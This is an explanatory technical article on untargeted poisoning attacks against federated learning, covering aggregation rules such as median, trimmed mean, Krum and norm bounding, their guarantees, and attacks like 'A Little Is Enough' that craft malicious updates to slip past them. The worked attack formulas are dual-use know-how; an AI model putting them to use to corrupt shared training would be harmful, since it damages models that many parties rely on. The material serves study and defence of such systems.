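# Untargeted poisoning of federated learning by malicious clients, and what it owes to knowing the current global model

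## How a federated round works and what each side can see

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate parties keep to themselves. Each party (a client) trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them into one shared model and sends it out again. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the name and the basic method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They worked at Google and had phones in mind, since what people type and photograph is useful for training but private. In *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a survey of the field, Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) report that Google uses the technique in its Gboard keyboard and Apple in the software that recognises "Hey Siri". They also list proposals for drug discovery,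 medical imaging and reinsurance.

Whoever controls a client can send back changes designed to spoil the model for everyone, and the server cannot see the data those changes supposedly came from. Researchers disagree about how much harm this can do. Some argue that the server can contain it by combining the changes more cautiously, others that a small minority of clients can wreck training anyway, and others that the systems companies actually run would suffer little harm. Much of the disagreement concerns what the attacker knows. Federated learning is unusual in this respect because the server has to send clients the current model so that they can train.

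### One round of training

In each training round t, the server picks n of the N clients. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's system, in which a phone is available for training only when it is idle, charging and on an unmetered network, and the server typically picks a few hundred of the available phones. The server sends each selected phone a training program and the current global model θ_t. The model is a list of numbers called parameters. One of the small image classifiers that McMahan and colleagues trained has about 1.66 million of them.

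Client k now trains on its own dataset D_k. Starting from θ_t, it takes a small batch b of samples, computes how the model's error on that batch would change with each parameter (the gradient), and moves the parameters a short step in the direction that reduces the error:

θ ← θ − η_c ∇ℓ(θ; b)

Here ℓ is the error, or loss, and η_c is the client's learning rate, which sets the length of the step. The client works through all its batches in this way, usually several times over, and ends at its own version of the model, θ_k. What it returns is the difference, its update:

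Δ_k = θ_k − θ_t

If the client took only one step, over all its data at once, Δ_k would simply be the gradient with its sign reversed, multiplied by η_c. With many steps the relation is looser, but an honest update still points roughly in the direction that lowers the loss on that client's data. The server then combines the n updates and moves the global model:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t + η·A(Δ_1, …, Δ_n)

The function A is the aggregation rule and η is the server's learning rate. If too few clients report in time, Google's server abandons the round. Otherwise, it sends θ_{t+1} to the next selection of clients. Avent and colleagues estimate that training a model on phones takes about 500 to 10,000 rounds.

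The original aggregation rule is federated averaging, a weighted average in which a client counts in proportion to the amount of data it has. If client k reports m_k samples, its weight is

p_k = m_k / (m_1 + … + m_n)

and the new global model is the weighted average of the locally trained models, Σ p_k θ_k. Because the weights add up to one, this equals θ_t + Σ p_k Δ_k. Federated averaging is therefore the general formula with a weighted average for A and with η = 1. Reddi, Charles and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Federated Optimization*, rewrote the method in this form, with equal weights, and showed that the server could then treat the averaged update as a gradient with its sign reversed and take longer steps, shorter steps, or steps that depend on earlier rounds.

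Averaging the parameters of neural networks works only if the networks started from the same values. McMahan and colleagues trained two small digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images, for 240 steps each, and averaged their parameters. The average was a bad model when the networks had started from different random values, but when they had started from the same values, it did much better on the full training set than either network alone. In a federated round, the common starting point is θ_t. A server that sent different models to different clients to hide the true one would risk undermining the averaging it relies on.

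The formulas do not ensure that a client computes Δ_k honestly. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) states in its algorithm that a malicious client may send an arbitrary value. Plain averaging multiplies that value by the client's weight p_k, so a client with a weight of one hundredth can compensate by sending an update a hundred times as large. Robust aggregation rules are meant to prevent this by replacing the average with something like a median.

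### What the server cannot check

A federated server cannot inspect the training data, as an engineer in a data centre could, so it cannot check whether a client has labelled every picture of a cat as a dog. This rules out many standard defences, which Avent and colleagues reviewed. Filtering out anomalous samples requires access to the samples. Pruning suspicious units from a trained network requires clean data resembling the clients' data. Methods that rely on redundancy, or on shuffling data among workers, assume that the server has the data or may move it.

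The server does not know how much data a client has. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, pointed out that each client declares its own m_k, the sample count that sets its weight in the average. Suppose nine clients hold 100 samples each and a tenth, which also holds 100, claims 9,900. Its weight rises from 10 per cent to about 92 per cent, and its update can look normal. A server can cap or ignore the declared counts, but then honest clients with a lot of data have less influence than they should.

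The server also cannot check an update by repeating the calculation, because Δ_k is the result of training from θ_t on D_k, and the server has θ_t but not D_k. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, offer a partial solution. A client could use one to prove that its update has some stated property, such as lying within a certain range, without revealing the data. In 2019, Avent and colleagues described using these proofs efficiently in federated learning as an open problem, partly because producing them adds to the client's work.

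Another approach is attestation, in which hardware on the device certifies the software running on it. Google's system uses Android's attestation to confirm that the phone and the app are genuine. Bonawitz and colleagues claim only "some protection" from it, and they do not address people who feed in misleading data from unmodified phones. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025) proposes attesting the training itself. A protected recorder on the client logs the program's execution path and its use of critical variables. The client signs this log together with the update and a round-specific challenge, so that it cannot pass off an old update as new, and the server checks the log for signs of tampering. Such a check would make it much harder to submit an arbitrary Δ_k, but it would not establish that the labels in D_k were right,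 since the correct program produces a normal log even when run on mislabelled data.

The server has θ_t and the n updates, which it can compare with one another unless the system uses secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. The comparison is difficult because honest updates differ. People type in different languages and photograph different things, and McMahan and colleagues treated this variation in clients' data, called heterogeneity, as a defining feature of federated learning. With phones, the server often also lacks a record of a client's past updates. Google's devices take part anonymously, and Avent and colleagues expect that a given phone will probably help train a given model only once.

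### What the client receives

The server sends each chosen client a complete and exact copy of θ_t. In their table of threats, Avent and colleagues state that a malicious client can inspect every message from the server, including the current model, in the rounds in which it takes part, and can tamper with the training. The client can run the model on any input, compute its gradients, and test a malicious change on its own copy before sending anything.

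An attacker cannot read the current global model, θ_t, just by having a phone with the app on it. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) stress in *Back to the Drawing Board* that the model that makes suggestions to the user is not the one being trained. Typing on the keyboard and watching its suggestions therefore does not reveal θ_t. To read the parameters, the attacker has to break into the device and take control of the part of the software that communicates with the server.

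Access also depends on selection, and here two kinds of federated learning differ sharply. In the cross-device kind the clients are phones or other small devices, from thousands to billions of them, and the server picks a tiny fraction in each round. In the cross-silo kind they are organisations such as banks or hospitals. Avent and colleagues give a typical range of 2 to 100 silos; *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) speaks of dozens or hundreds. Most or all silos take part in every round, so a malicious one has the current model from the beginning of training to the end. An attacker with phones has it only now and then. If the attacker controls a fraction c of a large population and the server draws n devices at random, the chance that at least one of the attacker's devices is among them is

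1 − (1 − c)^n

If the server randomly samples 1,000 devices per round, an attacker who controls one device in a thousand receives the current global model in about 63 per cent of rounds, and one who controls one in ten thousand receives it in under 10 per cent. In the other rounds, the attacker has only an out-of-date copy.

In a standard round, clients can see the whole model they train, though the server could in principle hide it from them. Avent and colleagues discuss doing this by training inside a sealed part of the client's processor or by training on encrypted parameters that the client cannot read. They judged in 2019 that many phones lacked suitable hardware, that the available hardware might not be powerful enough, and that computing on encrypted parameters required a great deal of computation for deep networks.

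### Kinds of attack

Untargeted poisoning lowers the model's accuracy on inputs in general. A targeted attack makes the model fail only on particular inputs or classes, and a backdoor attack makes it fail on inputs that carry a chosen feature or trigger. The term "Byzantine client" is common in papers on untargeted attacks. It comes from distributed computing, where a Byzantine machine is one that may output anything, through malice or malfunction.

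Even a modest loss of accuracy from an untargeted attack can matter. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a handwriting model that would reach 85 per cent accuracy if every client were honest, but reaches between 78 and 82 per cent under attack. The operator has no honest run to compare it with, and may well conclude that 80 per cent is what the task allows.

An attacker can produce a bad update in two ways. In model poisoning, the attacker writes Δ_k directly, and it need not correspond to any data. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts only the samples or labels in D_k and lets the ordinary training program compute the update. The simplest version is label flipping, which changes every label y to C − 1 − y, where C is the number of classes, C is even, and the classes are numbered from 0. Corrupted data always ends up as some update, so model poisoning can do anything data poisoning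 can. Whether the reverse holds is disputed. Avent and colleagues conjectured that it does not, but knew of no proof.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows and when it acts. A white-box attacker has the parameters of the global model, while a no-box attacker has neither these nor the model's outputs. An online attacker reworks the attack during training, while an offline attacker prepares it once, before training starts. Combined with the choice between model and data poisoning, these distinctions give eight cases, of which Shejwalkar and colleagues consider only two realistic. One is white-box, online model poisoning, because an attacker who can write updates has already broken into the client, and so has the model and no reason not to use it each round. The other is no-box, offline data poisoning, by someone who can corrupt what a phone records but cannot get into the software.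 They exclude attackers who have the model but only corrupt data, arguing that such attackers could do more damage by writing the update themselves. This is a reasonable prediction of behaviour unless the server can verify that clients ran the proper training program, in which case even an attacker who can read the model can only corrupt data. Avent and colleagues do allow for a client that takes part repeatedly and alters its training data as training proceeds.

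### Four things an attacker may know

Discussions of "the attacker's knowledge" conflate four things: the global model, the honest clients' data, the honest clients' updates, and the aggregation rule. A malicious client receives the global model when it is selected for a round, but it would have to obtain each of the other three in a different way.

To get the honest clients' data, the attacker would have to break into those clients one by one. Shejwalkar and colleagues regard this as impractical and leave it out of their analysis. But the attacker has the data on the clients it already controls, which may resemble the honest clients' data.

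The honest clients' updates would be worth more than their data, because they are what the server is about to combine with the malicious one. Under plain averaging, an attacker that knew all of them and all the weights could make the result equal any vector v it liked, from a single client j, by sending

Δ_j = (v − Σ_{k≠j} p_k Δ_k) / p_j

Shi and colleagues mention what they call an extreme case of this, in which the attacker sends the opposite of the honest clients' total so that the round cancels out. But clients do not receive one another's updates, and in Google's system all traffic is encrypted. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also object, in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, that an attacker waiting for honest updates before making its own has to wait for the slowest client and may then miss the round's deadline.

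An attacker that knows the current global model, θ_t, can partly make up for not seeing the honest clients' updates. If it also had an honest client's data, it could run the training itself and get nearly the same update, with small differences due to the random order of the batches. If it has only its own clients' data, it can train honestly on that data and average the resulting updates to estimate the honest clients' combined update. Several of the attacks that Shejwalkar and colleagues review start from such an estimate, which we can call the benign reference, and then push the malicious update away from it. The estimate requires an up-to-date θ_t, because the same data produce a different update at a different stage of training. It also requires the attacker's data to be reasonably typical, which is less likely the more heterogeneous the clients are.

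The server runs the aggregation rule and does not tell clients during the round which rule it uses. Shejwalkar and colleagues nevertheless assume that the attacker knows it. This assumption favors the attacker but is not absurd, since a guess would often be right. Chen and colleagues list fourteen federated-learning platforms, all of which offer federated averaging, and only three of which list a robust rule among their security guarantees.

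Papers use different names for these kinds of knowledge. Shejwalkar and colleagues use "white-box" for access to the global model in any round in which the server has picked one of the attacker's clients. Avent and colleagues use "stale white-box" for access through a client that takes part in occasional rounds, and keep "white-box" for an attacker that can inspect the parameters directly, for instance one with a large pool of devices. Elsewhere in the same survey, they also write of white-box access to other clients' updates. For Shejwalkar and colleagues, "full knowledge" means having every client's data and "partial knowledge" means having only the compromised clients' data. Other attack papers use the same two terms for knowledge of honest clients' updates, and sometimes of the aggregation rule as well. Chen and colleagues instead use "restricted access" for an attacker with the global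 model and its own clients' data, and "exterior access" for one that also has honest clients' updates. To interpret a result about a "full-knowledge" attacker, a reader therefore needs to check which of the four kinds of knowledge the attacker had.

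## The case that the server can bound the damage without seeing data

When the server averages the updates it receives, one malicious client can make the result anything it likes. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves this for every rule that adds up the updates with fixed non-zero weights, and presents a rule that a minority of clients cannot control in this way. Other researchers have since designed many more. These rules all assume that the server, without seeing the data, can estimate what the honest clients would have produced alone from the n updates it receives, most of which are honest.

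### Why averaging fails

The proof is the calculation already given for plain averaging. The malicious client subtracts the other clients' weighted updates from the result it wants and divides by its own weight. This works for any non-zero weights because nothing limits the size of an update. The server could defeat the attack by setting the malicious client's weight to zero, but only if it knew which client to exclude.

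An attacker that only wants to spoil the model does not need to know the other clients' updates. It can send a huge vector in almost any direction, and the honest updates will be too small to correct for it. If it knows the current global model θ_t, it can also nearly choose the next one. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes an attacker that wants to replace θ_t with a model θ*. With n equally weighted clients and a server learning rate of 1, it sends n(θ* − θ_t). The next global model is then θ* plus the honest clients' contribution, which is small if training has nearly converged. The paper is about backdoors, but θ* could also be a model that fails on everything.

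### Median and trimmed mean

Consider a model with a single parameter. Four honest clients send updates of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, and a malicious one sends −50. The honest updates average 1.0, but all five average −9.2, so the model moves in the wrong direction and about nine times as far as it should.

The median of the five numbers is 1.0. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses the coordinate-wise median, which extends the median to models with many parameters. For each parameter, the server sorts the n values it receives and takes the middle one. If fewer than half of the clients are malicious, this value cannot lie outside the range of the honest values, however extreme the malicious ones are.

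Yin and colleagues also analysed the trimmed mean, in which the server removes the k largest and k smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest. With k = 1, it removes −50 and 1.1 from the example and averages 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which gives about 0.97. If k is at least f, the number of malicious clients, any remaining malicious value lies within the range of the honest ones. The server therefore has to guess an upper limit on f, which it does not need for the median. If it guesses too high, it discards honest values unnecessarily.

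Both rules require little computation. The server sorts n numbers for each of the model's d parameters, which takes on the order of d·n·log n operations.

Yin and colleagues tried the two rules on handwritten digits divided among 40 machines, two of which trained on flipped labels. With plain averaging, a simple classifier reached 88.0 per cent accuracy when all the machines were honest and 76.8 per cent with the two malicious ones. The median raised that to 87.2 per cent and the trimmed mean to 86.9.

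### Krum and Multi-Krum

Because the median treats each parameter separately, it may assemble an update that no client sent. Blanchard and colleagues' rule, Krum, picks one client's whole update instead. Two malicious clients could defeat a rule that picked the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Suppose a second attacker joins the five clients above and sends −9.2, the average of all six updates. The first attacker has already dragged that average away from the honest values, and the server would select it because the average minimises the total squared distance.

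The server could resist this trick by examining every group of n − f updates and using the most tightly clustered one. With 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, there are about 17 trillion such groups. Krum is a cheaper approximation, in which the server

1. computes the squared distance between every two updates,
2. gives each update a score, which is the sum of its squared distances to the n − f − 2 updates nearest to it, and
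3. uses the update with the lowest score.

In the example with five clients and f = 1, each score covers an update's two nearest neighbours. The two updates of 1.0 score 0.01 each, those of 0.9 and 1.1 score 0.02 each, and −50 scores about 5,192, so Krum returns 1.0. Krum can still select a malicious update, but at least two of the neighbours counted in its score must be honest, so Krum can select it only if it is close to honest updates.

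Krum's proof requires n > 2f + 2, which allows up to 48 malicious clients in 100. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) showed that Krum tolerates any f below n/2 if it ignores the f farthest updates instead of f + 1. Krum's running time grows as n²(d + log n). For 100 clients and a model with 1.66 million parameters, like the image classifier that McMahan and colleagues trained, that is about 17 billion basic operations per round, compared with about one billion for the median.

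Krum uses only one update, whereas Multi-Krum averages the m best. Blanchard and colleagues proposed running Krum m times and removing the selected update each time, which multiplies the work by m. They also suggested computing the scores once and averaging the m updates with the lowest scores, but left open whether this was safe. Later papers generally use "Multi-Krum" to mean this one-pass version. With m = 4 in the example, it averages the four honest updates and returns exactly 1.0.

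### Norm bounding

The server can also keep the average and limit how long each update may be. The length, or norm, of an update is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, written ‖Δ_k‖. Before averaging, the server shrinks any update longer than a bound M:

Δ_k ← Δ_k · min(1, M / ‖Δ_k‖)

Norm bounding does not change an update's direction. If M = 1.2 in the example, the honest updates pass unchanged and −50 becomes −1.2, so the average is 0.56. The model moves in the right direction, but only a little over half as far as it should. Norm bounding never excludes anyone, so a malicious client always keeps some influence. However, f malicious clients among n can together contribute at most fM/n to the average. The damage therefore grows gradually with their number, and the rule does not remove it completely even when there are few of them.

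Sun and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round, one of them malicious. In most rounds, 90 per cent of honest updates had norms below 2. A bound of 3 stopped the backdoor attack and hardly affected accuracy on the main task. For untargeted attacks, *RoFL* (2021) reports an impact of less than 6 per cent under tight bounds. The untargeted attack also needed a much looser bound than targeted attacks to become effective. This makes sense because ruining a whole model takes a larger change than altering its answers on a few inputs.

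M is hard to choose. If the bound is too tight, it slows honest training. A bound that suits the early rounds may be far too loose later, because honest updates shrink as training proceeds, as *FLAME* (2021) observed. Suppose 19 honest clients each send 0.05 late in training and one malicious client sends −1.2, which the bound of 1.2 allows. The honest updates sum to only 0.95, so the model moves backwards. To address this, *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) sets M to the median norm of all the updates received so far. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025) uses the median of the current round, but notes that a malicious update shortened to the median can still be longer than some honest ones. It therefore cuts suspicious updates to the smallest norm in the round.

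A practical advantage of norm bounding is that the server does not have to compare clients' updates. To compute a median or run Krum, the server ordinarily has to see the individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. With a norm bound, each client could instead prove cryptographically that its own update is short enough, as Sun and colleagues suggested. *FedGraM* (2025) describes norm bounding as widely used in practice and easy to combine with cryptographic tools.

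The table compares the rules. The running times leave out constant factors.

| Rule | Malicious clients tolerated | Does the server need to know f? | Running time | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | None | No | nd | −9.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | f < n/2 | No | dn log n | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean (k = 1) | f ≤ k, with k < n/2 | An upper limit | dn log n | 0.97 |
| Krum | f < (n − 2)/2; f < n/2 if modified | Yes | n²(d + log n) | 1.0 |
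| Multi-Krum, one pass (m = 4) | f < n/2 if modified | Yes | n²(d + log n) | 1.0 |
| Norm bounding (M = 1.2) | No threshold; harm grows with f | No | nd | 0.56 |

The example makes all of these rules look more effective than they are, because −50 is easy to spot and attacks designed to pass the rules use values much closer to the honest ones. The case for containment therefore rests mainly on proofs that cover every possible attack.

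### What the proofs promise and assume

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues claim in *Brief Announcement* that Krum guarantees that training converges even if almost half of the clients are malicious, when there are many clients. Blanchard and colleagues assume that malicious clients can coordinate and that they know the aggregation rule and all the honest updates. Yin and colleagues allow them complete knowledge of the system. If the conditions of these theorems hold, knowing the current global model cannot help an attacker break the bound, because the bound already allows for an attacker that knows more than that.

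For Krum, the guarantee concerns direction. Let g be the true gradient, the direction in which the loss increases fastest. In the theory, each honest client sends an unbiased estimate of g, and the server steps the opposite way. Blanchard and colleagues require the rule's expected output to make an angle of less than 90 degrees with g, by a definite margin, so that the loss tends to fall when the server takes small steps. They also require the output not to vary too wildly. Krum meets both requirements if

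η(n, f) · σ_tot < ‖g‖

where σ_tot is the typical distance between an honest estimate and g, and η(n, f) is a factor that depends on the number of clients and attackers (it has nothing to do with the learning rate η). For 100 clients and 10 attackers, their formula gives a factor of about 21. Honest estimates must then typically lie within about a twenty-first of the gradient's length from the true gradient. A client can reduce its error by averaging over more samples, but the error falls only with the square root of their number. If the error on one sample is as large as g itself, each client needs a batch of about 430.

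Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge that this condition eventually fails in any successful training run, because the gradient shrinks towards zero near a minimum but the noise may not. Their theorem therefore guarantees only that training reaches a region where the gradient is small relative to the noise in honest updates. Malicious clients may be able to steer the model within that region.

Yin and colleagues instead bound how far the final model can be from the best possible one. They assume that each of n clients holds s samples drawn from the same distribution, and that a fraction α of the clients is malicious. Ignoring constants, logarithms and the number of parameters, the error for the trimmed mean is of the order

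α/√s + 1/√(ns)

provided that the server's guess at α is not far too high. The median has an additional term, 1/s. The second term in the formula is the ordinary error from having only ns samples, and the first is the price of the malicious clients. For problems with a bowl-shaped loss (strongly convex ones), Yin and colleagues proved that no rule can achieve a better rate. With 100 clients, 400 samples each and a tenth of the clients malicious, both terms equal 0.005 and the median's extra term is 0.0025. With 25 samples each, the first two rise to 0.02 and the extra term to 0.04, so the trimmed mean has the better guarantee when clients hold little data. Neural networks do not have bowl-shaped losses. For them, the theorem promises only that training passes through a point where the gradient is small.

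These formulas leave out the number of parameters, d, and including it weakens the guarantees considerably for large models. One condition in the proof for the median implies that n must exceed 4d times a logarithmic factor. For a model with 1.66 million parameters, that means more than 6.6 million clients in every round, whereas Google's server typically picks a few hundred. The trimmed mean is not subject to this condition, but the full version of its error bound grows in proportion to d. Under weaker assumptions about the gradients, *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) puts the worst-case error of either rule at √d times the best achievable, a factor of about 1,300 for the same model. These are worst cases, and the median did well in the digit experiment with far fewer machines than the theorem requires. But for a neural network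 of even modest size, the evidence that the median works comes from experiments and not from this theorem.

The theorems also assume that each honest client computes a gradient at θ_t, whereas clients in federated averaging usually take many steps before replying. They assume that honest gradients vary by a limited amount around a common value, which is reasonable when all the clients have similar data but much less reasonable for phones whose owners write in different languages. Finally, they assume that honest clients form a majority in every round. If 30 per cent of a large population is malicious and the server draws only 10 clients, at least half of the selected clients are malicious in about 15 per cent of rounds. With 100 clients per round, this almost never happens. *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (2026) proposes also shortening the aggregated update,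 so that even a round with a malicious majority can move the model only a limited distance.

### A recent statement of the theory

Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, treat the server's problem as one of estimating an average. The server wants the average of the honest updates, does not know which those are, and should be judged by how far off it can be in the worst case. An error of a given size matters less when honest updates are themselves widely scattered, so they divide by the scatter. Their robustness coefficient for an aggregation rule A is

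κ* = sup ‖A(Δ_1, …, Δ_n) − Δ̄_S‖² / V_S

where S is a group of n − f clients that might be the honest ones, Δ̄_S is their average update, and V_S is the average squared distance of their updates from Δ̄_S. The symbol "sup" means the largest value, or the limit of the largest values, over all possible updates and all such groups. A rule is robust if κ* is finite.

In the example, the four honest updates have V_S = 0.005. The trimmed mean differs from their average by 1/30, so its ratio is about 0.22. The plain average differs by 10.2, so its ratio is about 20,800. The attacker can raise that ratio without limit by sending a larger number, so the plain average's κ* is infinite. With the norm bound of 1.2, the ratio is about 39. A fixed norm bound limits the damage per round, but it isn't robust in this sense either, because as the honest updates get closer together, V_S goes to zero while the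 shift caused by the malicious client remains.

No rule can have a κ* below f/(n − 2f). Suppose that four of five clients send 0, one sends 1, and f = 1. If the client that sent 1 is malicious, the honest clients all agree and a robust rule must return 0. If the malicious client is instead one of those that sent 0, the honest average is 0.25 and V_S is 0.1875. The server has the same five numbers in both cases, so it must again return 0. Its squared error is then 0.0625, and dividing by V_S gives one third, which equals f/(n − 2f). With 100 clients, the floor is 0.125 for 10 attackers and 2 for 40, and no rule is robust once f reaches n/2.

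Bareilles and colleagues narrowed the range for the coefficients of Krum and Multi-Krum but did not find their exact values. For 100 clients with 10 attackers, Krum's κ* lies between about 1.2 and 6.6; an earlier bound in *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) gives 6.75. When Multi-Krum averages the best 90 updates, its κ* lies between 0.5 and 2.6. The ranges overlap, so they do not prove that Multi-Krum is better here, though the researchers cite several experiments in which it was more robust and trained faster. They call their result the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, but the 2022 paper that modified Krum had already proved a guarantee for what appears to be the same version of Multi-Krum, using a different measure of robustness.

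An earlier theorem connects the coefficient κ* to training. If the server uses a robust rule, training approaches a model that minimises the honest clients' loss, with a remaining error that is at most proportional to κ* and also depends on how much the honest clients' data differ. This is a weaker claim than that training converges with almost half of the clients malicious. The bound on the harm is low when attackers are few and honest clients are alike, but it rises steeply as f approaches n/2.

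### When most clients are malicious

An attacker that can easily create fake clients may outnumber the honest ones, and then none of the guarantees above applies. Two recent proposals address this by giving the server something extra. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs only one honest client, but the server must hold trustworthy data on which to test the clients' models, and every client must take part in every round.

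*LiD-FL* (Liu, Shan and colleagues, 2024) avoids the need for data on the server by keeping a list of q models instead of one. In each round, the server picks a model from the list at random and sends it to a randomly chosen client, which trains it and returns an update. The server adds the updated model to the list and sends all q + 1 models to every client, and each client votes for one. Each honest client votes for the model with the lowest loss on its own data, and the server drops the model with the fewest votes.

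If a fraction γ of the clients is honest, the list must contain at least 1/γ models, rounded down. Suppose 30 per cent are honest and q = 3. After training, the list has four models, and the one with the fewest votes has at most 25 per cent of the total. If the honest clients all vote for the same good model, that model gets at least 30 per cent and stays on the list, whatever the other clients do.

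Training is slow, however. A round is guaranteed to make progress only if the server happens to pick both the best model and an honest client, which in this example has a probability of 1/3 × 0.3, or one in ten. The server must know a lower limit on γ, and every client must download and test the whole list in each round, which would be a heavy load for phones. Liu and colleagues prove convergence only for strongly convex losses and clients whose data come from the same distribution, though they also report good results with neural networks. At the end, the server has a list with at least one good model but no data to test the models on, so each client has to choose one by testing them on its own data.

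## The case that a small minority can wreck training anyway

A server can easily exclude a client that sends −50 when the others send values near 1. An attacker that can estimate what honest clients will send can instead stay close to those values and push the result a little in every round. Researchers published several such attacks between 2019 and 2022. In their experiments, typically with about a fifth of the clients malicious, the attacks reduced the accuracy of some models trained with Krum, the median or the trimmed mean by tens of percentage points. These results are consistent with the proofs behind those rules, because the attacks stay within the error that the proofs allow.

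### The attack as an optimisation problem

In 2021, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, put these attacks into a common form. The attacker starts from the benign reference Δ_b, its estimate of the honest clients' combined update. Each of its f clients then sends

Δ_m = Δ_b + γu

where u is a harmful direction and γ sets how far the update goes in that direction. The attacker wants the γ and u that maximise

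‖Δ_b − A(Δ_m, …, Δ_m, Δ_{f+1}, …, Δ_n)‖

This is the distance between the benign reference and the update that the server computes when clients f + 1 to n are honest. The formula includes the aggregation rule A, so an attacker usually gains nothing by making γ too large. Krum, for example, selects an honest update over a malicious one with a very large γ, and the distance falls back to roughly what honest training would give.

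Robust rules sort values or select some updates over others, so the attacker cannot solve this problem by following a gradient. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr fix the direction u and search for the best scale γ by trial and error, simulating the server's rule on the updates the attacker knows. Earlier attacks have the same form but choose u and γ more crudely.

### One parameter, seven clients

Suppose five honest clients send 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 for one parameter. Their mean is 1.0 and their standard deviation, which measures how far values typically lie from the mean, is 0.28. Two malicious clients both send 0.717, one standard deviation below the mean. An honest client sent a lower value, 0.6, so 0.717 does not look suspicious.

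The server now has 0.6, 0.717, 0.717, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. A trimmed mean that drops the two lowest and two highest values leaves 0.717, 0.8 and 1.0, which average about 0.84. The median is 0.8. Plain averaging would give 0.92, which is closer to the honest mean than either robust result.

The trimmed mean would do no better if it removed both malicious values. If both attackers send 0.5, the server removes their values along with the two highest, which are honest. It then averages 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 to get 0.8. The result is the same if they send −50. The damage comes from removing the high honest values, and its size depends on how widely the honest values are spread.

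### Why small shifts add up

A shift of 0.16 in one round is small compared with the differences between honest clients. But those differences are partly random, and the random part tends to cancel over time, while the attacker can push in the same direction every round. Suppose that late in training the honest updates for this parameter average zero, with the same spread as before. The average of seven honest updates would vary by about 0.11 from round to round. Over 100 rounds, these random variations would typically add up to about 1.1, while a steady shift of 0.16 would add up to 16.

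The parameter usually does not drift that far, because the honest updates pull it back more strongly the further it moves from its best value. It settles where the pull equals the push. If the honest updates close a tenth of the gap each round, a push of 0.16 holds the parameter 1.6 away from its best value. If they close only a hundredth, it ends up 16 away. Training still converges, but to a worse model. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr observed this in all their attacks and concluded that a proof of convergence is not enough for neural networks, because training can converge to many poor solutions.

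The attacker can do this to every parameter at once. Each shift may hardly affect the loss, but a model with a million parameters has a million of them. Spreading the change also helps to conceal it from rules that compare whole updates. Let V be the average squared distance of the honest updates from their mean. If a malicious update differs from that mean by z standard deviations in every coordinate, its average squared distance from the honest updates is

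(1 + z²)V

Two honest updates are typically about 2V apart by the same measure, so when z is below 1, the malicious update is closer to the honest updates than they are to one another.

With 51 clients, 10 of them malicious, Krum scores each update against its 39 nearest neighbours. If the malicious clients all send the same update with z = 1, nine of that update's neighbours are identical copies at distance zero and the other 30 are honest, so its score is about 60V. An honest update scores about 78V. Krum selects the update with the lowest score, so it picks a malicious one.

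### How far an update can go unnoticed

The value 0.717 in the example comes from the formula that Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, proposed. For each parameter j, the attacker estimates the mean μ_j and standard deviation σ_j of the honest values, and all its clients send

μ_j + zσ_j

The paper assumes that honest values follow a bell curve, which is symmetrical, so the attacker can either add zσ_j or subtract it, as in the example. The choice doesn't depend on which way the model is learning. The attacker can estimate the mean and standard deviation from its own clients if their data are typical.

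To choose z, Baruch and colleagues ask how far out the malicious value can be while still becoming the median. The attacker needs a majority, so

s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f

honest clients must happen to send something even further out (the brackets mean rounding down). The largest suitable z is the one at which a bell curve has a fraction s/n of its values beyond z. With 50 clients, 24 of them malicious, s is 2. About 4 per cent of a bell curve lies more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so z = 1.75. With fewer malicious clients, the formula allows much less. For 12 out of 51 it gives about 0.6.

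Baruch and colleagues nevertheless used z = 1.5 in tests with 12 malicious clients out of 51, and z = 1 in tests with about 10. The attack still worked, so the formula is evidently conservative. They tested the attack on two standard image sets, MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR10's small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. In both cases, they divided the images so that all clients had similar data.

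On CIFAR10, the model reached 59.6 per cent accuracy without an attack. With a fifth of the clients malicious and z = 1, Baruch and colleagues report drops of 28 per cent for plain averaging, 45 for a form of trimmed mean, 52 for Bulyan and 66 for Krum. These must be proportions of the original accuracy, since a fall of 66 percentage points would take accuracy below zero. Accuracy under attack was therefore about 43, 33, 29 and 20 per cent. Another of their tests supports this reading: when all the clients shifted their values by one standard deviation, accuracy was 20.9 per cent, about what one would expect with Krum if it kept selecting the malicious update.

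Bulyan is a 2018 rule designed to fix a weakness in Krum. Because Krum uses only total distance, a malicious update with one enormous error can pass if it is otherwise ordinary. Bulyan applies Krum repeatedly to select n − 2f updates and then, for each parameter, averages the selected values nearest the median. This removes a single enormous error but not small errors spread across many parameters. The selection can also increase the attacker's share of the updates. If 12 malicious updates out of 51 all survive it, they make up 12 of the remaining 27, or 44 per cent.

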